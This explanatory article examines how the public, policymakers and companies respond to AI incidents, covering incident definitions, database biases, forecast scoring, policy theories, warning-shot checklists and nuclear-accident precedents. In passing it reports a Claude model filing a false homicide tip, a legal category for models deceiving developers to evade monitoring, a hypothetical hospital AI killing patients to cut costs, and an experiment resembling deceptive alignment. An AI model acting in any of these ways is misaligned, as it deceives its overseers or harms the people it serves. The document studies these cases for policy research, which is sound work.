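# Predicting how the public, policymakers and companies respond to AI incidents

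## AI incidents, responses to them, and how a forecast is tested

Researchers who study responses to AI incidents try to predict what people will do after an artificial intelligence system causes harm or comes close to it. They draw on political science, opinion polling, the history of disasters and the study of forecasting. Their work matters because some plans for AI safety depend on a political change that has not happened yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments now build the means to halt dangerous AI development, and use them if the political will appears. One question for forecasters is whether a serious AI failure would create that will or only brief news coverage.

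### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses roughly these definitions and notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of reported AI harms, has a stricter test for near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. The editors record a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

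Such differences in definition change the count. For example, in July 2026 Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, went offline for less than an hour, and users filed more than 2,000 outage reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the monitor classed the outage as one. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) states that nobody was injured, no rights were violated, and the service was not critical infrastructure. The label appears to conflict with the OECD's own definition, which requires harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure.

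AIID's rules would exclude the same outage. Atherton and McGregor leave out routine downtime unless it has serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care, and they add that thousands of reports do not make an outage an incident.

Legal definitions are narrower still. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. On a plain reading of the rules, a one-hour outage meets neither definition, so it counts only in the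 OECD's monitor, as one incident.

The laws differ from the databases in more than strictness. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Sidhu and colleagues read the EU definition as resting mainly on harm that has occurred and leaving out near misses.

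A warning shot is an incident or demonstration, short of catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger apparent to people who can act on it. Barnett and Scher also count catastrophes as warning shots, and they define a warning shot by its result, which is that the world becomes "much more aware" of the risks from advanced AI. That definition is hard for forecasters to use, because nobody can tell on the day of an event whether it qualifies. It also makes the claim that warning shots raise awareness true by definition. A usable forecast has to start from features visible at the time, such as the number of people hurt or the company involved, and treat awareness and action as separate things to predict.

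### Incident databases as evidence

Studying what usually follows an AI incident requires a list of incidents, and the public lists contain only those that somebody noticed and recorded. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted about half of them. Reporting was voluntary and unrewarded, and the most frequent sources were American and European news outlets.

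One editor's choice of where to search can affect incident counts. The AI Incident Database (AIID) added 148 incident records between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns against reading the cluster as a measure of how often such harms occur in Kosovo.

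The OECD's monitor relies on news coverage rather than a few volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service gathers more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated matter. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since, so a jump in the series around that date may reflect the new method. The hazard category is also very wide. By late November 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,438 entries, including a bank's forecast of job losses and a researcher's warning of catastrophe by 2027.

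This reporting bias especially distorts the study of responses. An incident that leads to a lawsuit or a recall generates more articles, which makes an editor or a news-sorting program more likely to pick it up. Incidents that everyone ignored tend to go unrecorded. The share of recorded incidents that drew an official response therefore probably overstates the share among all incidents. The records also don't always make clear what happened. In one coding of 100 cases, the AI Incident Database lists 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

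Forecasters do better to count a deadline from the day an incident is disclosed, because officials may not learn of it until long after it happens. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model that Anthropic had set to perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A forecast about official action "within 90 days of the incident" would have had nine days left by then.

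### Who responds, and what can be counted

The relevant groups are the public, policymakers (legislators, regulators and other officials) and organisations (chiefly the companies that develop AI systems and the companies and agencies that use them). The outcomes below can be checked, unlike "a strong reaction".

| Responder | Outcome | What a forecaster would count |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Shift in opinion | Change in the share giving one answer to a poll question with identical wording, before and after |
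| Policymakers | Hearings held | Sessions on the incident or its type of harm within a fixed period |
| Policymakers | Bills introduced | New bills that address the type of harm |
| Policymakers | Laws enacted | Yes or no by a set date, with the provisions named |
| Policymakers | Enforcement | Fines, orders, recalls or suspensions under existing law |
| Organisations | Product withdrawn | Yes or no, and for how long |
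| Organisations | Safety practice changed | A documented change in testing, access, monitoring or review |

Atherton and McGregor count only concrete actions taken because of the incident, and they exclude general policy announcements with no tie to it. Applying the rule takes judgement, because an action that follows an incident may have had another cause. For example, a company that had planned a change for months may announce it the week after an accident.

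A model can predict one of these outcomes well and another badly because different people produce them, under different constraints. In December 2025 the Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after one of its vehicles struck two pedestrians (the incident is in Atherton's list). A city with authority over the service could act alone. In the United States a single member of Congress can introduce a bill, but a law normally needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. A model based on the volume of news coverage might predict hearings and bills well, because they are easy ways for politicians to show attention, but be almost useless for predicting laws, which also depend on who controls each chamber and what else is on the calendar.

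Some responses are also harder to measure than others. If two polls each question 1,000 randomly chosen people, a difference of less than about four percentage points could plausibly be due to sampling chance, so a real shift of two points would go undetected. Changes in safety practice are even harder to measure, because a company can make one without telling anybody, or announce one and not carry it out.

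Even an enacted law can be a poor measure of what people care about, because its content can change before it passes. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, defined safety incidents in terms of the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The question "Will New York enact the RAISE Act?" would have the same answer whether that version passed or the final one, which Sidhu and colleagues report uses California's definition instead.

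### Explanation, prediction and cause

A model can explain past responses and still be useless for forecasting. Suppose a historian shows that one accident led to a law because a determined senator took up the cause, while nobody did so after a similar accident. Even if this is right, the explanation doesn't help predict the response to the next accident if nobody could have identified the senator beforehand. Hindsight makes the problem worse because once a law exists, the events before it look like steps towards it. A forecasting model may use only what people could have known on the day of the forecast.

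Conversely, a crude rule such as "most incidents lead to no new law within a year" may forecast well without explaining anything.

The effect of an incident is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose public concern about AI has been rising by one point a month, and it rises by three points in the month of an incident. The naive estimate of the effect is three points. If the earlier trend would have continued without the incident, the estimate falls to two, and it may be lower still if a film about killer robots came out that month. Over longer periods, growing use of AI can lead to both more incidents and more AI bills, so the two can rise together even if no incident influenced legislators.

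A stable correlation may be enough if the aim is only to predict, but someone deciding whether to publicise an incident in the hope of changing policy needs to estimate the effect of publicity on policy.

### Testing a forecast

The easiest test to run is a hindcast, in which a model predicts past events from information that was available before they happened. Hindcasts supply many cases quickly, but later knowledge can easily leak into them. For example, between May and July 2026, AIID's editors added an entry about earthquake alerts on Android phones that reportedly failed in Turkey in February 2023. A researcher who downloads the database today and predicts responses as if from the end of 2023 is using a list that did not exist then. Using an archived copy from the time fixes this, but the researcher may still choose, half-knowingly, the variables that turned out to matter.

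A forecast registered in advance closes that gap. The forecaster publishes a probability, a deadline and the rule for deciding the answer. This can be slow, since a question about whether a law will pass within two years can take the full two years to settle.

A forecast should be more accurate than a simple standard, usually the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases (the reference class). Suppose, using invented figures, that 4 of 40 past incidents led to a new law within a year. The base rate is then 10%. But if only 8 of the 40 involved a death, and 3 of those 8 led to a law, the base rate for a new incident with a death is 37.5%, based on far fewer cases. There is no formula for choosing the right class. Counting the cases is also contentious because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, there is no agreed rule for whether repeated failures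 of one system are one incident or many.

The Brier score turns the comparison into a number. For each event, take the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; square the gap; then average over all events:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In an imaginary example, a legislature holds a hearing after an incident and the company withdraws its product, but no law passes by the deadline. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, gave probabilities for these outcomes beforehand, and their forecasts are compared with base rates from earlier incidents.

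| Event | Outcome | Ana | Ana's squared gap | Ben | Ben's squared gap | Base rate | Base rate's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing held | 1 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.0900 |
| Product withdrawn | 1 | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.40 | 0.3600 |
| Law enacted | 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.80 | 0.6400 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.057** | | **0.218** | | **0.153** |

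Ben's forecasts were closer than Ana's on two of the three events, but Ben scored much worse overall because squaring the errors gives a confident mistake a lot of weight. Ben also scored worse than a forecast using only the base rates, which required no insight into the incident.

Squaring also ensures that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score for that event is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p.

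Three events are weak evidence, however. If the law had passed, Ana's score would have been 0.257 and Ben's 0.018, reversing the result. The three outcomes also come from one incident and are probably correlated, so they provide less information than three unrelated events.

Scores can also mislead when an outcome is rare. If one incident in twenty leads to a law, a forecaster who always answers 0% will average 0.05, which is better than Ana's 0.057 but reflects no skill. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with a base rate for the same outcome. If a model scores lower on laws than on hearings, the reason may simply be that laws are rare.

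### Forecasts that depend on an incident

Many of the forecasts that matter most for AI policy are conditional, meaning they give the probability of one event if another happens. A forecaster might say that Congress has a 60% chance of passing an AI safety law within a year if an AI system kills 100 people in 2027, and a 5% chance if none does. If none does, whether Congress passes a law tests the 5% forecast. The 60% forecast is void because its condition was never met. A rival's forecast of 10% under that same condition is also void, so the outcome can't show which of the two was better.

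Researchers can still check whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent by also asking for the chance of the incident itself. If the incident has a 10% chance, and a law has a 60% chance with the incident and a 5% chance without it, then the overall chance of a law is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5%. A forecaster who elsewhere gives 30% is being inconsistent, though consistent forecasts can also be wrong. Researchers can also ask about milder incidents, which happen often enough to produce a record, but skill at predicting the aftermath of a robotaxi collision may not carry over to a disaster that kills 100 people. The gap between 60% and 5% is not an estimate of how much the incident itself changes the chance of a law, because a world in which AI kills 100 people probably differs in other ways, such as how widely people use AI and how worried they already were.

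Everybody also has to be able to recognise when the condition has been met. "If there is an AI incident in 2027" is useless as a condition under the OECD's practice, because the OECD says its monitor detects about 30 incidents and hazards a day. The same words would describe a much rarer event under the EU's definition of a serious incident, so two forecasters with identical views could give very different probabilities for what follows if they used different definitions.

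## Theories of how an incident leads to policy

Forecasting whether Congress will pass an AI safety law after a disaster requires some idea of how the disaster would lead to the law. Since the 1970s, political scientists and risk researchers have proposed several mechanisms, nearly all based on cases unrelated to AI. In each, harm alone isn't enough to change policy. The mechanisms differ in what else has to happen and how long advocates have to act.

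To compare the theories, suppose an AI agent that manages part of a bank's software freezes card payments in several American states for two days. Nobody dies, but millions of people cannot buy food or fuel.

### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. Political scientists often mentioned such events but seldom studied them systematically before Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), which examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. He found that most of these events change which issues dominate the agenda in their policy area. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise.

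The event first exposes a possible failure of existing policy. Groups that already wanted change use it as evidence and recruit supporters, while groups that benefit from current policy try to contain the issue, for example by calling the event a freak accident. The outcome then depends largely on which side is better organised. Birkland's full definition also requires that the public and policymakers learn of the event at nearly the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to prepare their account. Many AI incidents become public more slowly. A developer that discovers a fault through its own records can investigate, fix it and draft a statement before anyone outside knows.

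After the frozen payments, this theory predicts hearings and a fight over what to call the event. The bank would describe a software fault, and AI safety groups would describe a failure of autonomous agents. Banking already has its own committees, regulators and lobbyists, so the incident could easily change banking policy without changing AI policy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, cautions that these events work differently in different policy areas and at different times, so a forecaster can't simply apply a rate from oil spills to AI incidents.

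### Multiple streams

John Kingdon's theory, from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), puts more weight on what advocates did before the event. Kingdon carried out 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the theory to an older model of organisations, the "garbage can", in which problems and solutions exist independently and meet somewhat unpredictably.

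Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of an event. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, whether or not anybody currently wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. A policy window is a period when all three coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say these windows are often brief.

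Someone has to join the streams, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. He wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). They have to prepare early because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone can use them.

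A forecaster who accepts this would look up the bills that existed before the payments froze. If the only finished proposal was for testing AI agents before release, Congress would be more likely to pass that than anything else, whether or not testing would have caught the fault. If no proposal was finished, Congress would probably hold a few hearings, and legislation would wait for the next window.

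The politics stream is the hardest to use for prediction. An analyst can check in advance whether a draft bill exists, but favourable politics are easiest to recognise after a bill has passed. The analyst can also explain any failure by saying that the streams never met.

Kingdon's interviews also suggest that the type of harm matters. In a summary for an MIT course, Mowl reports that Kingdon found transport policy more sensitive to crises than health policy, partly because the impacts were more concentrated. The harm from a robotaxi crash is similarly concentrated, while the harm from chatbots' bad medical advice is spread over thousands of users.

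### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), by Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, the top level of government can attend to only a few issues at once and leaves the rest to small communities of specialists. The book calls a community dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. The monopoly controls an issue and has a simple, attractive public image that supports its control. As long as outsiders accept that image, the monopoly absorbs pressure and policy changes only slightly.

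Change begins when a competing image of an issue attracts people who had stayed out of it. They may take the issue to a different venue, such as a state legislature or a court, where the specialists have less control. Press coverage, public concern and official activity then reinforce one another, and a little more pressure can produce a large change in policy. The new agencies and rules remain after attention moves to other issues.

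Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of American crime policy in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three trends was the main cause.

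According to the theory, a large policy change may follow either one event that nobody can ignore or a long series of minor ones, the last of which need not be bigger than the others. The frozen payments could therefore lead to a sweeping law if earlier incidents had already damaged AI's image as a source of economic progress, and to almost nothing if they had not. This makes it hard to predict the response from the size of the incident. It would make more sense to track whether groups new to the issue, such as state attorneys general or churches, were already getting involved.

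In another essay in the same collection, Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson make a prediction that is easier to test: public priorities should show up less in government activities with more procedural obstacles. They compared Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem with several measures of government activity on the same topics, and procedural obstacles accounted for most of the pattern they found. This supports forecasting hearings and laws separately.

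### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about the public. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described five stages through which attention to a domestic problem usually passes:

1. Some experts or interest groups worry about the problem, but most of the public does not.
2. Dramatic events, or something else, alarm the public. People are confident that the country can solve the problem fairly quickly.
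3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices, including from many who benefit from things as they are.
4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and by then another issue is usually reaching its own second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that began during the alarm almost always survive.

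After the frozen payments, most people might support "making AI safe" until they learned that it meant slower or more expensive services. A bill would have the best chance of passing before then. But Downs didn't say how long each stage lasts and expected the lengths to vary by issue, so his theory can't be used to estimate how long that would take without other data.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if only a minority suffered from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting or had stopped being so. Today's AI harms mostly fall on a minority, and many people benefit from the systems responsible. But AI keeps producing startling news, so the public may not get bored. The first condition might also stop holding if job losses became widespread, because a majority could then be suffering.

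Peters and Hogwood tested part of this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) by looking at when the American government reorganised itself to deal with an issue. Reorganisation peaked in the period of greatest public concern or the one immediately after. A forecast that stopped at the peak of news coverage would miss some of the response.

### The social amplification of risk

Some small accidents cause an uproar, while the public largely ignores dangers that kill many people, such as smoking. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain the mismatch in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). In their framework, information about an event passes through "stations", which include scientists, public agencies, news media, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station drops some of the information, interprets the rest and passes on a new message, which may be stronger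 or weaker than the original. Heavy coverage, dramatic presentation and open disagreement among experts tend to strengthen the message, and words with frightening associations can too.

People then respond according to their values and the groups they belong to, and their responses in turn affect sales, regulation, insurance or trust in related technologies. For example, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. An AI company may likewise suffer from a competitor's accident.

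The most useful part of the framework for AI is probably signal value, which is what people infer from an event about future events. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great concern if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control. By this reasoning, the frozen payments would cause more alarm if engineers admitted they did not know why the agent had acted than if they found a typing error within the hour. The same incident might cause less alarm five years later, when people were used to AI agents.

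An incident at Twitter in September 2020, described in Shaffer Shane's *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (2023), fits the theory well. A user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, and Twitter's cropping algorithm cut Obama out of both. Many people repeated the test with their own pictures, including cartoon characters, and Twitter soon abandoned the algorithm. Shaffer Shane attributes the spread partly to the test's format, which anyone could copy. A forecaster who looked only at deaths or financial losses would have expected no response.

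Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a full theory would ever predict public reactions. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* points out that "amplification" is ambiguous, because it could mean that coverage gets louder or that the danger gets bigger. Kasperson and colleagues also deny that there is a "true" risk that the public then distorts. That leaves no baseline, so a researcher can describe almost any reaction afterwards as amplified or muted.

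### Where the predictions differ

| Theory | What starts the change | Is a ready proposal necessary? | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events | A sudden, harmful event | Not for a change in the agenda | Depends on which groups mobilise |
| Multiple streams | An event or political change that advocates can link to a proposal | In practice, yes | The window is short |
| Punctuated equilibrium | A new public image of the issue, after one large event or many small ones | Not explicitly | Attention recedes, but new institutions remain |
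| Issue-attention cycle | Alarm, often after dramatic events | No | Attention falls once people see the costs, usually to a level above where it began |
| Social amplification | People taking an event as a sign of worse to come | No | Effects can spread to other industries and later generations |

If no AI bill existed when the payments froze, and Congress wrote and passed one within months, that would count against multiple streams. Public concern that stayed high for years after people understood the costs would count against Downs's theory. Punctuated equilibrium is harder to refute because it is compatible with both a huge response and no response, unless the forecaster names in advance which images and venues are shifting.

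The theories also overlap. Baumgartner and Jones built partly on Downs, and they use Kingdon's idea of an open window to describe the crime policy of 1968. Agreement between two of the theories about an AI incident is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods. A forecaster can combine the theories, but each added factor makes it easier to explain any past case, so past cases are less able to show that the combination is wrong.

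### A checklist for AI warning shots

In 2026 researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that calls for an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, published a checklist for warning shots. They count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By their criteria, it has to be:

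- likely, in that it could plausibly happen;
- timely, so that there is still room for prevention;
- visceral, so that people notice it and it makes an impression;
- sudden enough that people experience a "moment" and don't slowly get used to it;
- unexpected enough to make people reconsider what they believe;
- attributed to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible;
- followed by a backlash against AI development, as opposed to enthusiasm for more of it;
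- accompanied by an available response, with a well-formed policy and well-placed advocates.

The available response is essentially Kingdon's ready proposal. The researchers leave it out when they assess scenarios because it depends little on the type of incident. The table applies their reasoning to two scenarios and adds a judgement on the available response.

| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure |
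|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Plausible |
| Timely | Doubtful, if the crisis absorbs governments while AI development continues | Probably |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if daily life is disrupted |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful, after years of warnings |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | Yes, but mostly against pandemics | Yes, but mostly for cyber defence |

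A pandemic would shock people, but they might never connect it with AI. The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, and evidence that someone had engineered a virus would not show that AI had helped. An AI company's records might show it, if the company had kept them, could match them to the outbreak and was willing to hand them over. A careful attacker could avoid leaving such evidence by splitting the work among several accounts or running an open model privately.

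Even a clear attribution might lead to calls for more AI, to speed up vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA. A terrible pandemic also doesn't guarantee much prevention of any kind. The researchers put the toll of COVID-19 at between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and judge that society has since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

Cyberattacks on infrastructure have a longer record. In 2015 attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, to ransom. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Disruption to ordinary life seems to affect the response more than technical sophistication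 does.

Investigators may find AI's involvement easier to detect in a cyberattack than in a virus. In a recent breach of nine Mexican government agencies, the speed of the code changes pointed to AI. But confirmation can take a while. AI's part in a July 2026 attack on water utilities in Minnesota was still unconfirmed when the checklist appeared. If a hostile state were behind an attack, the public would probably blame that state, and AI companies could argue that defenders needed better AI.

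### Grading the criteria before the outcome is known

A forecaster could grade several of the criteria by the day of the incident. They can look up whether a bill exists. Pollsters can measure how unexpected a type of attack would be by asking people beforehand how likely they think it is. The timing of the harm shows whether it was sudden.

Backlash can't help predict the response, because it is part of the response. The same is true of "visceral" if it means that people noticed the event. Attribution is a judgement that the public may take months to reach, and nobody knows when it would be too late for prevention.

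Researchers could substitute facts that are visible early, such as how many people lost a service, whether there was video footage, and whether the AI's developer confirmed its involvement within a week. Two people who did not know what happened next could then grade past incidents from the first day's news reports, and the researchers could compare the grades with the hearings and laws that followed. The evidence offered for the checklist is reasoned judgement about future scenarios, which is much weaker.

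It is also unclear how to combine the grades. If a successful warning shot had to meet all eight criteria, and each independently had an 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). The 80% figure is invented, and the criteria are not independent. For example, a provider's admission that its model ran an attack might make both attribution and backlash more likely. Some criteria may also be unnecessary for lesser outcomes. Baumgartner and Jones allow for large policy changes after many small events, so suddenness may matter less than the checklist suggests.

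One way around the problem would be to get politicians or military leaders to agree in advance that a particular event, if it happened, should be a tipping point for action, as a contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests.

Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives a reason for doubt. According to Elmore, people in AI safety used to agree that they would call for a halt if a model ever showed deceptive alignment, which means pretending to share its developers' goals. When an experiment at Anthropic produced something like this, experts argued over whether it was what they had meant. But that agreement was informal, and the people who made it had no power to halt anything. A written condition that names who decides whether it has been met might work better.

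### The dispute over whether warning shots help

Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, expects a disaster to cause mostly confusion unless people already know how to interpret it. In Elmore's hypothetical example, an AI system running intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One blames a power cut, another blames a firmware update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has stopped paying attention, and some people are debating end-of-life care instead.

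The example is fictional, but real incidents have the same timing problem. If attention fades as Downs described, a correct attribution that takes a year may come too late to affect policy. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get their information from separate, algorithmically selected sources, which would make it even harder for them to agree on the cause.

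Elmore's answer is to educate people beforehand, so that they recognise the event quickly and know what it means and what to do next. This is compatible with the checklist's requirement that a warning shot be unexpected, as long as the education doesn't lead people to expect the event.

The writer Gwern, quoted by a commenter under Elmore's post, notes that a near miss can either alarm people or lead them to conclude that nothing bad happened and the danger was exaggerated. Some people draw that conclusion from the Cold War, because its many close calls never led to a nuclear attack.

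The public might also get the cause right and still draw an unhelpful lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a disaster humanity survives would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI. People might then act against that kind of AI and ignore superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that misuse had always been the real danger and that they needed to hurry to build better defences.

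A shock can also lead to drastic action that has little to do with its cause, as the Iraq war showed. In the late 1990s the Project for the New American Century, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to remove Saddam Hussein from power. George W. Bush campaigned as a critic of nation-building, and supporters of the think tank's ideas were one of several factions in his administration. After al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001, these supporters could argue that a hostile state with weapons of mass destruction might arm terrorists. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, although there was no good evidence that Iraq had been involved in the attacks, and found no stockpiles of such weapons.

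Kingdon's theory fits the invasion of Iraq well, since its advocates had a solution and were waiting for a problem. The public had not been demanding an invasion before the administration began to argue for one. An attack by criminals who used AI could similarly strengthen officials whose main fear is AI escaping human control, or officials who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. The occupation of Iraq went badly and hurt the war's supporters politically, which is a warning for either group.

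But Iraq is a single case, and people remember it because the response was so extreme. COVID-19 killed far more people than the September 11 attacks and led to no similar response. A forecaster in August 2001 could have listed the factions and their plans but would have struggled to say which one would prevail. For AI, it is probably more realistic to list the groups with finished plans and access to decision-makers, and give each a probability, than to predict a single response.

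Some writers reply that past industries are the wrong reference class for AI. They argue that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating an industry because their own lives were not at stake, whereas superintelligent AI would threaten politicians along with everyone else. Once leaders understood that, these writers say, they would treat it like a possible war with a rival power and would not wait for people to die before acting. The writers note that governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons could be before anyone had detonated one. They think that public statements by experts, or less harmful events such as the Hugging Face incident of 2026, could be enough to make leaders pay attention.

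The nuclear precedent supports only part of this. American leaders did act before they had seen a nuclear explosion, but they acted by building the bomb. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the terms. Leaders who came to see AI as a matter of war might therefore speed up its development.

The reply also depends on leaders believing the threat is real. Critics object that most people come to fear a danger more through vivid experience than through argument. Researchers can partly test this without waiting for a disaster, by checking whether legislators who think AI threatens their own lives are more likely to support restrictions than same-party colleagues who don't.

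## What followed disasters in other fields

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from disasters outside AI, such as nuclear accidents, epidemics and mass shootings. Some researchers compare a few famous cases in detail, which can show how a disaster led to a policy but not how often that happens. Others gather data on dozens or thousands of events, including many that changed nothing. These larger studies give less reason to hope that a disaster will improve policy.

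### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Officials contradicted one another, and a film about a similar accident had opened 12 days earlier. A presidential commission investigated, the federal regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and by December the industry had founded an institute to inspect its own plants. No treaty followed, because other governments saw the accident as an American problem they could learn from.

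American nuclear safety rules were already getting stricter before the accident, and companies had cancelled many planned plants, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that activists used to argue for controls on a technology. The accident may therefore not be what ended the growth of American nuclear power.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both sides in the Cold War belonged, adopted two binding conventions only five months after the accident, as Flakus and Johnson of the agency note. One requires states to report accidents that could send radiation across a border, and the other covers emergency assistance.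 The reporting convention took effect on 27 October, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

Diplomats had done much of the work before the accident. The IAEA had issued guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and experts from 62 countries drafted the conventions within five weeks. The Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines on reporting, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

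The conventions also required fairly little. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), states that the conventions do not concern the safe operation of plants or the prevention of accidents. They might not have sped up the Soviet warning, since the head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to grasp the scale of the accident. Governments did not agree on a binding convention on plant safety until 1994.

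In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima, a Japanese nuclear plant, and the accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA (2011) announced on 22 September that its members had endorsed an action plan. That was almost as fast as in 1986, but the plan was not binding, which several European countries had criticised (Trend, *IAEA member states approve nuclear safety action plan*, 2011). Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 convention so that the safety standards for new plants would also apply to old ones. The head Swiss regulator said that too many countries could not have ratified this for domestic reasons (World Nuclear News, *Regulators decide against convention change*). In 2015 the parties settled for a declaration of principles.

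Differences between the proposals, as well as between the disasters, may explain why Chernobyl led to binding rules and Fukushima did not. In 1986 governments promised to warn and help one another. The Swiss amendment after Fukushima could have forced them to pay for expensive work on ageing reactors, so it might have failed after Chernobyl as well.

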